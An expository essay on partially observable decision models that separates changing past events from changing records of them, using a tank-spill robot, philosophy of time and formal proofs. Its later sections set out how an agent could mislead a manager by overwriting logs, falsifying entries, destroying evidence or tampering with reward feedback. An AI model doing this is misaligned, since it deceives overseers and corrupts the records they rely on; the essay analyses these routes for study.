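# Altering Records of Past Events Versus Altering Past States in Agent Models

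## States, observations, histories and records

An agent can change what happens next, and it can sometimes change what people later conclude about past events, but it cannot change the past events themselves. Suppose a storage tank spilled overnight and a maintenance robot comes on duty in the morning. The robot can mop the floor and tighten the valve, but it cannot change the fact that the tank spilled. If the robot has write access to the tank's log, though, it may be able to replace the entry "spill" with "no spill", and a manager who reads the log that afternoon will probably conclude that the tank did not spill.

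Everyday language does not clearly distinguish changing the past from changing a record of it. People say "rewriting history" when someone has rewritten a document. This ambiguity is harmless until someone builds a system that rewards or supervises an agent based on such documents. In a formal model of an agent, the writer must choose between the two meanings, because each quantity needs its own symbol.

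### The model

The standard model of an agent that acts on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The model came from operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes its connection to work in artificial intelligence, using the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot sometimes stays in place when it tries to move, and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. Machine maintenance and bridge inspection, older examples mentioned in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012), are closer to the tank. The agent has to stop the machine or close the bridge to find out its condition, and may still miss a flaw.

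A POMDP is a tuple (S, A, Ω, T, O, b₀, R), with these parts:

- **S** is the set of states. A state sₜ holds everything about the modelled world at time t that matters for what happens next.
- **A** is the set of actions the agent can take.
- **Ω** is the set of observations, meaning all the readings the agent could receive.
- **T** is the transition function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
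- **O** is the observation function. O(o | s′, a) is the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a has led to state s′.
- **b₀** is the initial distribution, which gives the probability of each starting state.
- **R** is the reward function. R(s, a) is the number the agent earns for taking action a in state s, and the agent's goal is to make the expected total as large as possible, usually with later rewards discounted.

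Authors vary the list slightly. Kaelbling and colleagues leave b₀ out of the tuple and introduce it when they discuss beliefs. Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Embedding Tree Search*, include b₀, add the discount factor, and let the reward also depend on the next state. In all these versions the reward depends on the true state, whether or not the agent or anyone else ever learns what that state was.

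The transition function T makes the Markov assumption that, given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next state do not depend on earlier states. T runs only forward, from a state and an action to the state that follows, so a later action cannot change an earlier state.

The observation function represents imperfect sensing. Spaan's simplest case has two states and a sensor that is right 80% of the time, so a reading shifts the odds between the states but doesn't show for certain which one holds. If both states always give the same reading, the agent learns nothing from it. A sensor may also report on something that has already happened. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an observation can depend on the previous state, and that a modeller can convert such a case to the usual form by enlarging the state space. The present state then has to include some trace of the earlier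 one, such as a wet floor.

### What the agent has to go on

A complete run of the model is a trajectory, which contains every state, observation and action in order. The agent never sees all of it. Its history, hₜ = (a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), is the true sequence of its own actions and observations up to time t, without the states. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) describes the history as the "observable fragment" of the trajectory. Some theorists leave out states entirely. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define an environment as a rule that gives the probability of the next observation from the history and the latest action. This definition is simpler, but it includes no past states to compare with a record, so the distinction between past states and records is easier to see in the full POMDP.

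From its history the agent can work out a belief, which is a probability distribution over states. Each new action and observation changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front reweights it by how well that state fits what the agent has just observed. The symbol ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

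Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. The agent initially assigns each of those three a probability of one third. It then moves east, an action that succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west, and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for the first cell, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth cell rises to about 0.74. The agent received the same observation both times, and it narrowed down its position by combining these observations with its memory of its moves.

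An agent can have beliefs about an earlier state as well as the current one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert venue that has to judge whether people are old enough to drink. The initial state is the attendee's true age group, and the two groups are equally likely. The robot sees only whether the person looks mature, an impression that is correct two times in three. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each initial state after any later history. If the person looks mature and the robot has no other evidence, the probability that they are old enough is 2/3.

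The two kinds of belief can differ greatly in quality. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief about the current state a sufficient statistic because, once the agent has it, more detail about past actions and observations would not improve its estimate of that state. This result applies only to the current state. For example, a robot looking at a dry floor can be sure that the floor is dry but not know whether it was wet at midnight.

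A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Solinas and colleagues define it as a mapping from histories to action probabilities, while *Missingness-MDPs* defines it as a mapping from beliefs. An optimal agent in a standard POMDP does equally well under either definition, because the belief contains everything useful in the history.

### The free history

Both definitions of a policy implicitly assume that the agent has a perfect record of its history and needs no resources to keep it. The policy is a function of hₜ, which is by definition the sequence that actually occurred. The standard model's tuple has no entry for where the agent stores its history, how much space the history takes up or who else can write to it.

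*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives the usual name for this, perfect recall: the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out that most formalisms for decision-making in AI assume perfect recall, and that the assumption looks natural because designers generally have plenty of reliable memory available. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it exactly in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*. They group together the positions that an agent cannot tell apart. A group has perfect recall if every route into it passes through the same sequence of earlier groups and the same actions by the agent, so an agent there can reconstruct its own past. It can reconstruct only what it observed and did, so it may still never learn whether the tank spilled.

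A two-state problem that Spaan takes from earlier work shows how much the assumption matters. The two states look the same to the agent. In each, one action moves the agent to the other state and earns a reward of r, while the other action leaves it in place and brings a penalty of r. The action that earns the reward in one state brings the penalty in the other. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two and will be penalized at most once. An agent with no memory that always repeats one action will be rewarded at most once and penalized at every other step. With r = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the alternating agent gets a total of at least 8, and the repeating agent gets at most −8.

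Any agent that is built has to keep its history somewhere. Spaan notes that storing the whole sequence, the obvious method, takes memory that grows without limit. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) states that to operate effectively in a POMDP, an agent needs memory mechanisms that retrieve its history. One design puts the memory outside the agent. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, the agent reads a set of memory bits along with each observation, and some of its actions only change those bits. *The act of remembering* (2020) applies a similar design to a task in which every state looks the same and the agent earns its reward only by taking three actions in the right order, so it must rely on what it has saved about its earlier actions. The contents of such a physical memory can be wrong, unlike the history hₜ, which is by definition what the agent did and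 observed.

### Records

A record Lₜ is stored information at time t, such as a log, a memory or a measurement, that someone takes to show what happened earlier. ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the international standard for records management, similarly defines records as "information created, received and maintained as evidence" by an organisation or person. The most familiar kind in computing is the log. The draft *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of events within an organisation's computing assets.

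Neither definition requires the record to be true. ISO treats reliability as a separate characteristic, which a record has when readers can trust it as a full and accurate account. It recommends that people with direct knowledge of the event, or systems in routine use, create records at the time or soon afterwards. There would be little need for this advice if every record were reliable.

The physicists Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, propose a stricter standard for when one part of the world counts as a memory of another. The state of the first part at some read-out time must match some feature of the second part at another time or over a period, and the match must hold for more than one possible course of events. They deny that a camera chip is a memory if it can record only one particular scene, so that its owner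 has to insert a new chip whenever anything in the scene changes. By this standard, a log sheet that comes out of the printer with "no spill" already on it is not a memory of the tank, even on nights when the tank stays sound. Nor is a log that a robot sets to "no spill" every morning regardless of what happened.

The stricter test explains what makes a record worth reading, but it is too strict as a definition here, because the doctored log causes trouble when the manager treats it as evidence. From here on, a record is anything used as evidence about the past, whether or not it should be. One part of the physicists' account still applies. The state that matters is the record's state when someone reads it, which may differ from its state when it was written.

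When people say "the log shows a spill", they conflate three things: the earlier state, in which the tank either spilled or did not; the observation, which is the reading a sensor produced; and the record, which is the log entry for that reading. Engineers who work with sensor data make similar distinctions. W3C's *Sensor, Observation, Sample, and Actuator (SOSA) Ontology* (2017), a vocabulary from the web standards body, distinguishes a tree, its height, the act of measuring that height and the result, say 20 metres. (SOSA uses "observation" for the act of measuring, whereas in a POMDP the word means the resulting value.) W3C's *Semantic Sensor Network Ontology* (2025) notes that interpreting a sensor value requires knowing what was under observation, which property the sensor measured, and where and when.

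The link from state to observation and the link from observation to record can each fail without the other. A faulty sensor can give a wrong reading that the log stores accurately. The log can also be wrong when the sensor's reading was right, either because the entry was recorded incorrectly or because someone changed it later. The manager sees the same words on the screen in both cases.

### The tank

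The spill can now be set up with numbers. The clock starts at time 1, when the tank either spills or does not.

| Time | What happens | Symbol | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tank spills or stays sound | s₁ | Spill 0.3, no spill 0.7 |
| 2 | The sensor takes a reading and writes it to the log | o₂ (reading), L₂ (log entry) | The reading is right with probability 0.9 |
| 3 | The robot may act | a₃ | The robot's policy decides |
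| 4 | The manager reads the log | L₄ | Depends on L₂ and on a₃ |

The 0.3 and 0.7 are the initial distribution. The 0.9 belongs to the observation function. After a spill, the sensor writes "spill" with probability 0.9 and "no spill" with probability 0.1, and after a quiet night these probabilities are swapped. The sensor reports at time 2 on what happened at time 1, so the state at time 2 has to include a trace of the spill, such as a puddle. The log is also part of the world, so the state at any moment includes the log's contents at that moment.

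The robot receives the same reading that goes into the log, so o₂ is part of its history. At time 3 it may clean up, do nothing or, if it has access to the log, change the entry. The set-up doesn't specify the reward, since the robot's reasons for choosing an action depend on what its designers reward. The manager knows the values 0.3 and 0.9 but never sees the tank, the puddle or the sensor. The manager sees only the log at time 4, L₄, which may differ from L₂.

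## Why a later action cannot change an earlier state

In the tank example, the tank spills or stays sound at time 1 and the robot acts at time 3, so the robot is clearly too late to affect whether the tank spills. A short proof is still useful because it shows which features of a POMDP make the robot too late, and what kind of world the model would not fit.

### The proof

Take a run of n steps. The world starts in some state. At each step the policy picks an action, the transition function moves the world to a new state, and the observation function produces a reading. The probability of the whole run is the product of the probabilities of these events:

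P(run) = b₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · O(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ), for t = 0, …, n − 1

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the policy picks action aₜ after the history hₜ.

Now pick an earlier time k and ask for the distribution of sₖ alone. This means adding up the probabilities of all the runs that have the same sₖ, and it is easiest to work backwards from the end:

1. The last observation, oₙ, appears in only one factor, O(oₙ | sₙ, aₙ₋₁). The agent is certain to receive some observation, so this factor adds up to 1 over all values of oₙ and drops out.
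2. The last state, sₙ, now appears only in T(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁). This adds up to 1 as well, because the world must end up in some state.
3. The last action, aₙ₋₁, now appears only in π(aₙ₋₁ | hₙ₋₁), which adds up to 1 because the agent must do something, even if that is waiting.

The last step of the run has disappeared. The same three sums remove the step before it, and so on back to time k, which leaves

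P(run up to time k) = b₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · O(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ), for t = 0, …, k − 1

The distribution of sₖ is found by summing over everything else that happened before time k. This sum includes no action from time k onwards and no part of the policy that governs those actions. Two policies that agree before time k therefore give sₖ the same distribution, even if they differ completely afterwards.

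The tank example has three factors: the probability of a spill, the probability of the reading given what the tank did, and the probability of the robot's action given the reading. Suppose the robot mops when the reading is "spill" and otherwise does nothing.

| | Robot mops | Robot does nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| No spill | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1 |

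If the owner reprograms the robot to mop every morning, all the probability moves into the first column, but the row totals are still 0.30 and 0.70.

A visitor who sees the robot mopping, and who knows its policy but not the reading, should assign probability 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, to the tank having spilled. The later action is good evidence about the earlier state but does not influence it. The owner could confirm this by making the robot mop on randomly chosen mornings. The tank would have spilled before 30% of those mornings, the same rate as for any other morning.

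The proof covers only probabilities, so it doesn't rule out that mopping turns some spills into quiet nights and an equal number of quiet nights into spills. We can rule this out by writing each transition as a function, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ), where uₜ is a random draw that represents all the chance in that step. Given the starting state and the draws, sₖ depends only on the actions up to aₖ₋₁, so later actions cannot change it. This claim is stronger than the one about probabilities, and it needs a stronger model, since many different functions f fit the same T.

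### The two assumptions

The proof works because each factor sums to 1 whatever happened earlier. Two assumptions guarantee this. The probability of a state depends only on the state and action just before it, and the policy depends only on earlier history, so the agent cannot base a choice on an observation it has yet to receive.

If transitions did not run forward in time, the probability of a spill at time 1 might depend on a₃. Summing over a₃ would then give a weighted average of several spill probabilities, and the robot's policy would determine the weights.

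A policy that uses a later observation causes a worse problem, because it may not define a probability distribution. Suppose the robot opens or shuts a valve at time 3, a perfect sensor reads the valve's position at time 4, and the robot can use that reading when it acts at time 3. If its rule is to do the opposite of the reading, every combination of action and reading has probability 0, so the probabilities sum to 0 instead of 1. If its rule is to copy the reading, "open" with "open" and "shut" with "shut" each have probability 1, so the sum is 2.

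Such cases can arise in the "intrinsic model" of the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen, so anyone using it has to check for them. The model lists the decisions, the options for each, and the information each decision may depend on, which can include the outcomes of other decisions. It doesn't specify the order of the decisions. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (2021) compares this with the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which come with a fixed causal ordering. In Witsenhausen's model, the information available to each decision determines whether a causal ordering exists.

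*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) states the condition in words. A system is causal if the decision makers can be ordered so that the only decisions that can affect what each one knows on its turn are those of decision makers ahead of it. Witsenhausen proved that every causal system is solvable, meaning that any set of strategies, together with any outcome of chance, leads to exactly one result. The valve robot fails the condition because its information depends on its own decision, and it cannot come ahead of itself in the order.

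The order of actions need not be the same every time. Suppose chance decides which of two workers reaches the tank first each night, and the second to arrive sees what the first has done. Whoever arrives first can affect what the other knows. The system is causal because each night has a definite order, even if that order changes from night to night. Andersland and Teneketzis, in *Information Structures, Causality, and Nonsequential Stochastic Control I*, developed conditions for such systems that include Witsenhausen's as a special case. They also gave examples of control problems in which every policy with a preset order does worse than some policy without one.

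A POMDP automatically meets Witsenhausen's condition because the time index supplies the order and hₜ contains nothing from later than t. If each of the agent's moves counts as a separate decision maker, as it does in this literature, the POMDP also has what *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) calls a classical information structure, in which each decision maker knows everything that earlier ones knew. The robot's inability to affect s₁ therefore follows from how the model is written, not from evidence about robots. If a robot could send signals to last night, the proof would still be valid, but a POMDP with these time labels would be the wrong model of that robot.

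### Learning about the past

The robot can learn more about s₁ but can't change it. Before anyone reads the sensor, the probability of a spill is 0.3. With probability 0.34 the reading is "spill", which raises the probability of a spill to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. With probability 0.66 the reading is "no spill", which lowers the probability of a spill to 0.03/0.66, or about 0.045. Weighted by the probability of each reading, the two updated probabilities average 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.3, the same as before the reading.

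The same thing happens with any evidence. Multiply the probability of each possible history h by the belief it would produce, and add up:

Σₕ P(h) · P(sₖ | h) = Σₕ P(sₖ, h) = P(sₖ)

By the earlier proof, nothing the agent does from time k onwards affects P(sₖ). So the agent's choices about what to look at, how often, and when to stop don't change the average of the beliefs it could end up with. A better sensor spreads those possible beliefs further apart, while a broken one leaves them all at 0.3.

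Selective checking is a good test of this, because it looks like a way to cheat. Suppose a robot takes a second, independent reading of the same quality only when the first one is "spill". There are now three outcomes:

| Readings | Probability | Belief in a spill |
|---|---|---|
| "No spill" | 0.66 | 0.045 |
| "Spill", then "no spill" | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| "Spill", then "spill" | 0.25 | 0.97 |

The average is again 0.3. But the guarantee covers only the average. If the manager calls out a cleaning crew whenever the probability of a spill is above 0.5, one reading leads to a call-out on 34% of mornings, and selective checking cuts this to 25%. The robot has changed how often the crew comes by choosing which honest evidence to collect. (In this case it is not a bad policy. Most of the call-outs it prevents would have been false alarms.)

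The guarantee also requires a reader who uses the right probabilities and knows how the evidence came about, so it doesn't cover a manager who doesn't suspect that the robot can edit the log. Where the guarantee holds, it defines precisely what it means to merely discover something, and the concept of an uninfluenceable learning process builds on this definition.

Nearly all observation is of something slightly earlier. *On Time chez Dummett* (Butterfield, 2014) compares how long it takes to observe a thing with how long the thing usually keeps the observed property. People can say "there is a blackbird on the tree" because light arrives long before the bird leaves. Smell is an exception, since the smell of burnt toast lingers after the toast has stopped burning. The tank's sensor works more like smell because it responds to what a spill has left behind.

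### Changing the past and affecting it

Philosophers who have examined the sentence "You can't change the past" find two claims in it, and the proof above establishes only one of them.

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) defines change as a difference between earlier and later stages of a lasting thing. A log changes if it contains "spill" on Monday and "no spill" on Tuesday. An event at a single moment has no earlier and later stages, so it cannot change, any more than a number can. It can undergo only "Cambridge change", in which a description of a thing starts or stops being true while the thing itself stays the same. One of Lewis's examples is a forgotten event that is later remembered. Deleting the log entry for a spill changes the spill only in this sense.

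But the same argument applies to the present and the future. Tomorrow's events have no stages either, so nobody can change them from what they will be into something else. On Lewis's account, people can still make the future different from how it would have been if they had acted otherwise. The robot affects tomorrow in this sense when it tightens the valve and so prevents a spill tomorrow. The question about the past is whether anyone can affect it in the same way.

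Lewis thinks time travel is possible in principle. His time traveller, Tim, goes back to 1920 and lies in wait one day in 1921 to shoot his grandfather, who lived until 1957. Tim has a good rifle, a clear view and plenty of practice. Relative to those facts he can kill his grandfather, but he can't relative to a larger set of facts that includes the grandfather's survival. Lewis holds that both statements are true and that they seem to conflict only because the meaning of "can" shifts with the facts considered. Tim will fail for some ordinary reason, such as a noise or a loss of nerve. His visit still affects 1921, which would have been different without him. So in a world with time travel, it would still be logically impossible for events to change, but the assumption that transitions run forward would be false.

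Philosophers still argue over Lewis's paper. The journal *Organon F* published a special issue on it in 2026. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on David Lewis's "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"* (2026), a philosopher's position on time travel can be measured by how far they agree with Lewis. In *On Lewis's Way Out*, Smith re-examines the familiar solution to the grandfather paradox and whether it is accurately attributed to Lewis.

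The proof therefore needs an assumption about influence as well as logic, and that assumption is more substantial than it looks. Mellor (1987), in *Fixed past, unfixed future*, points out that in Newton's theory of gravitation a planet's later positions determine its position at a given time just as fully as its earlier positions do. Being earlier is not enough to make a state fixed. In a POMDP, the difference between earlier and later states comes partly from b₀, the distribution that the modeller fixes at the start. For example, a trolley's next position might be its present position plus the agent's push. If the modeller fixes where the trolley starts, a later push makes no difference to where it was. If the modeller uses the same equation but fixes where the trolley must end up and works backwards, a harder push means that it was further back before the push. People fix the distribution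 at the start because that matches their experience of moving objects.

Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, asks whether experience could ever suggest that a later action had brought about an earlier event. In his first example, a father hears on the radio that his son's ship sank two hours ago with few survivors, and prays that his son was among them. The father is asking God to have saved his son at the time, not to undo a drowning. Since God knew beforehand that the father would pray, the request is at least coherent.

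The usual objection is that the son has already either drowned or survived, so the prayer is either useless or unnecessary. Dummett replies that the same reasoning would show that nobody should go to an air-raid shelter, because you will either be killed in the raid or not, so precautions are either useless or unnecessary. Anyone who rejects the shelter argument needs some other reason to accept the prayer argument. Similarly, the fact that the tank either spilled or didn't last night does not explain why the robot cannot affect what happened then, because it is equally true that the tank either will or won't spill tomorrow.

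Dummett imagines a chief who dances to make the young men of the tribe brave on a lion hunt. They travel for two days, hunt for two and take two days to return. The chief dances for all six days, although the hunt ends after four, and he reports that results were bad when a chief stopped early. Sceptics challenge him to dance after observers have returned and reported cowardice. If he dances and the report stands, this counts against his belief that dancing makes the men brave. If he finds he cannot move his legs whenever the men have been cowards, the bravery is causing the dancing. He might also dance and then learn that the observers were lying. If this happens often enough, he can keep his belief, but he can no longer judge how reliable any report about the hunt is without considering whether he is going to dance.

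Dummett concludes that nobody can hold all three of these beliefs about an action and an earlier event:

- The action makes it more probable that the event happened.
- The agent is free to perform the action or not.
- The agent can find out whether the event happened independently of whether they intend to perform the action.

Most people would give up one of the first two, but Dummett knows of no argument that would force this choice on someone who preferred to give up the third. In *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, Garrett (2016) accepts that bringing about the past makes as much sense as bringing about the future, but argues that it requires no limit on what the agent knows.

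A POMDP settles Dummett's puzzle by construction. Suppose the agent has history hₜ, and consider a state sₖ at or before time t. The policy picks aₜ from the history alone, so the factor π(aₜ | hₜ) is the same for every possible value of sₖ and cancels out when the agent updates its belief:

P(sₖ | hₜ, aₜ) = P(sₖ | hₜ)

The agent therefore learns nothing new about the past from its own choice. The visitor raised the probability of a spill to 0.79 after watching the robot mop, but the robot had already seen the reading, so mopping gave it no further evidence. The model gives up Dummett's first belief but keeps the second and the relevant part of the third, that the strength of the agent's evidence does not depend on what it is about to do.

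The father's prayer relied on someone who knew in advance what he would do, and environments with such a predictor fall outside the POMDP framework. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies decision processes in which the transitions and rewards depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its action. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box, which holds a small, certain prize. In the paper's version, taking both boxes always earns 5 more than taking one, for any fixed policy. Yet an agent whose policy is always to take one box earns 10, and an agent that always takes both earns 5. The contents of the box are an earlier state, and their probability depends on π, the rule for a later choice, so summing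 over the later action no longer removes the policy from the formula. With the policy held fixed, the contents are still the same whichever action the agent draws. Bell and colleagues also note that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the problem if the predictor guesses the action with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably.

### Is a hidden past state a fact?

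So far we have assumed that s₁ exists whether or not anyone knows it. But the modeller chose to include s₁, and a different modeller might not have.

Armstrong, a co-author of the concert-robot example, has a definition of counterfactuals for POMDPs that makes the problem visible. Suppose an agent has completed a history hₙ and wants to know what would have happened if it had acted differently from time t. It first uses everything it has seen, including what came after t, to work out the probability of each hidden state at time t. It then runs the model forward from those states with the other actions:

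P(other history | hₙ) = Σₛ P(sₜ = s | hₙ) · P(other history | hₜ, sₜ = s)

In each of two models, an agent chooses between two actions, r and w, and either action can lead to outcome 0 or outcome 1. The chance model has one starting state, and a fair coin decides the outcome after the agent acts. The fixed model has two equally likely starting states, one that always leads to outcome 0 and one that always leads to outcome 1, whatever the agent does. In both models, each outcome follows each action half the time, so no amount of data on actions and outcomes could distinguish the models.

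Suppose the agent chose r and got outcome 1. The probability that w would have given outcome 0 is 0.5 in the chance model, because the coin would have been tossed afresh, and 0 in the fixed model, because the agent must have started in the state that always gives outcome 1. Two models are counterfactually equivalent if they assign the same probability to every such counterfactual. These two models are not counterfactually equivalent, although they produce the same histories.

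A counterfactual about the other action cannot always show whether its outcome was already settled. The answer can be 0.5 even when it was, as in a third model with four equally likely starting states, one for each combination of an outcome for r and an outcome for w. The starting state settles both outcomes. Outcome 1 after r leaves two starting states possible, and w gives outcome 0 in only one of them, so the answer is again 0.5.

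The tank example has the same problem. Someone could model the robot's mornings with no tank at all, only a device that displays "spill" with probability 0.34, and the robot would see each reading just as often. Adding a puddle, a second sensor or a witness would show that this model is inadequate, but the modeler could always repair it by defining the "state" as the list of everything observed so far. The repaired model can fit any set of histories, but it contains no fact about whether the tank spilled. The observations alone therefore do not justify calling s₁ a fact. The better justification is that a single spill explains why the sensor, the puddle and the witness agree, whereas the repaired model only records that they do.

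In a 1969 article, Dummett explored the view that a statement about a past event can be made true only by traces of that event that still exist today. Moretti's *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past* quotes his statement of it. If that view is right, a robot that removes the puddle, the log entry and every memory of a spill has not only hidden the spill but removed it from reality. There would then be no distinction between altering all the records and altering the past.

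Dummett disliked this consequence, and one reason to resist it is what he called truth-value links. If "the tank is spilling" is true on Monday night, then "the tank spilled on Monday" ought to be true on Tuesday, whatever has happened to the log by then. *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, a student guide to the 1969 article, uses Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to make the difficulty more acute. Winston Smith has good evidence that a colleague exists and that the Party will soon erase every trace of him. An engineer who watches the tank spill and knows that the robot is about to clean up everything is in the same position, because the engineer can see on Monday that a true statement will soon have no evidence to support it.

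In *Truth and the Past* (2004), Dummett tried a different criterion: a statement about an observable event is true if a suitably placed observer would have observed it. For the spill, the observer would be someone standing beside the tank at time 1. Moretti argues that a statement about the past can still stop being true under this criterion. Suppose a man comes home to find his parrot dead and feathers in the cat's claws. He has good grounds for saying that an observer would have seen the cat kill it. Once he has tidied up and everyone has forgotten, those grounds are gone. Dummett did not assume that there is a definite truth about what an absent observer would have seen, because that would presuppose the realism he was trying to do without.

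The distinction between changing a state and changing a record largely does not depend on winning this argument. *The reality of the past* (2023), a course handout on Dummett's article, describes a local anti-realist, who is a realist about the present but not about the past. On this view, many possible histories are compatible with present memories and records, and a statement about the past is absolutely true only if it holds in all of them. Within each possible history, every statement is still either true or false.

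A belief in a POMDP has the same structure. It covers many possible trajectories, each with a definite s₁. In a trajectory where the tank spills and the robot later changes the log, s₁ is "spill" both before and after the change. The local anti-realist can accept this and every step of the proof, because both need only a model with hidden states. The local anti-realist also need not conclude from the doctored log that the tank stayed sound. If the model allows for doctored logs, the tank spilled in some of the trajectories that fit a "no spill" entry.

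The disagreement arises when all the traces are gone and someone claims that the tank spilled. A realist can say that the claim is true or false, even though nobody will ever know which. The local anti-realist can say only that the tank possibly spilled. A global anti-realist, who ties all truth to available evidence, objects even to supposing that something happened and left no evidence.

The dispute rarely arises for a simulated tank, because the programmer can save s₁ to a file that the simulated robot cannot reach, and everyone can compare the log with that file. A real tank has no such file, but the reward function R(s, a) of the standard model still depends on the true state, so anyone who defines one for a real tank assumes that the tank has a true state.

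## How records of the past come within the agent's reach

At time 3, the robot can alter the log but not last night's events, because the log exists in the present, like the mop and the valve. It is a sheet of paper or a pattern of charges on a memory chip. The entry "spill" describes time 1, but deleting it at time 3 affects only what comes after, as with any other action.

### Records belong to the present state

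The state has to include the log because the manager's decision at time 4 depends on what the log contains. If the modeller left the log out, the manager's behaviour would depend on an earlier reading that the present state no longer included, and this would break the Markov assumption. So the state has two parts:

sₜ = (xₜ, Lₜ)

Here Lₜ is the contents of the log and xₜ is everything else, including the tank, the floor and the sensor. The transition function then has to specify what each action does to both parts. For the log in the tank example, the rule is short:

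L₄ = "no spill" if a₃ = overwrite, and L₄ = L₂ otherwise.

The POMDP needs no new machinery for this. Overwriting an entry changes Lₜ in the same way that mopping changes xₜ.

*The act of remembering* gives a more general form of the rule for an agent with an external memory. It defines a memory-writing distribution, Γ(m′ | m, w, o, a, r, o′), as the probability that the memory changes from m to m′ when the agent chooses the writing action w, given the latest observation o, action a and reward r, and the next observation o′. How far the agent can falsify its memory depends on Γ. If the memory is a set of plain bits, the new contents are whatever the agent writes, "irrespective of what has actually happened". In another design, the agent chooses only whether to push its current observation into a buffer of fixed size, so it can never store an observation that it did not receive. It can still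 leave observations out, and each new entry pushes out the oldest one.

An agent may also write records without a special action for it. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained simple learning agents to find a goal on a grid of 13 by 13 cells. In one experiment the agent left a fading trail on the cells it visited, so it wrote and read a record simply by moving around. It earned reward only for reaching the goal, but a learner with 256 adjustable weights per action still did at least as well with the trail as a larger learner did without it.

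Most simulated environments rule out this kind of influence on the reward signal. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the secure feedback assumption as the assumption that the agent always observes the true reward. It holds when the program sends rewards through a channel that the agent cannot affect. REALab, a simulation platform built at DeepMind, drops this assumption by storing feedback in the positions of blocks that the agent can push.

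### Apparent backward influence

Let k be the time of an event and T the time when someone reads the records. Two quantities then need separate symbols:

- The actual past is φ(sₖ), where φ picks out the fact of interest, such as whether the tank spilled.
- The recorded past is ρ(L_T), where ρ is the reader's rule for drawing a conclusion from the records.

An action taken after the event and before the reading has no effect on the actual past, φ(sₖ), because the actual past depends only on sₖ and the earlier proof applies. The action may affect the recorded past, ρ(L_T), because L_T is part of a later state. Apparent backward influence occurs when a different action, with the starting state and all the chance draws held fixed, would have changed ρ(L_T) but not φ(sₖ).

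Suppose the tank spills one night and the sensor reads it correctly. The manager finds "spill" in the log if the robot mops the floor at time 3, and "no spill" if it overwrites the entry instead. The tank spilled in both cases. The robot does influence the log, and this influence seems to run backwards only because the log is about time 1.

Under this definition, the robot can change the recorded past honestly. After one quiet night in ten, the sensor wrongly writes "spill". If the robot then sees a dry floor in the morning and corrects the entry, it has changed the recorded past to agree with the actual past.

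The robot can also destroy a record without touching the log. If the manager judges by the floor instead, the puddle is the record, and the robot destroys it by mopping. Kumar and colleagues run into the same difficulty and say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that merely fails to maintain the feedback mechanism. They measure the difference between the value written to a register, their name for a physical object that stores a value, and the value later read from it. This measure detects a change to a stored value but not a value that was wrong when it was written.

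### Four points at which a record can mislead

An agent can interfere before a record exists, while the record is being made, afterwards, or when someone reads it. The first two rows of the table assume that the robot comes on duty before the sensor takes its reading at time 2.

| Point | What the robot might do | Retroactive alteration? |
|---|---|---|
| Before entry | Mop up the puddle before the sensor can detect it | No, because there is no entry yet |
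| At entry | Make the log store "no spill" when the reading is "spill" | No, because the entry is false from the start |
| After entry | Overwrite or delete the entry "spill" | Yes |
| At reading | Convince the manager that "spill" is the code for a routine test | No, because the stored entry stays the same |

Only interference after entry is retroactive alteration, but all four can produce apparent backward influence. That influence depends on the action coming after the event, whether or not the entry has been made. A robot that mops between time 1 and time 2 acts after the spill, so it changes the recorded past without altering any record. If the robot had covered the sensor the evening before, the log would be just as misleading, but the action would have come before the spill, so there would be no apparent backward influence.

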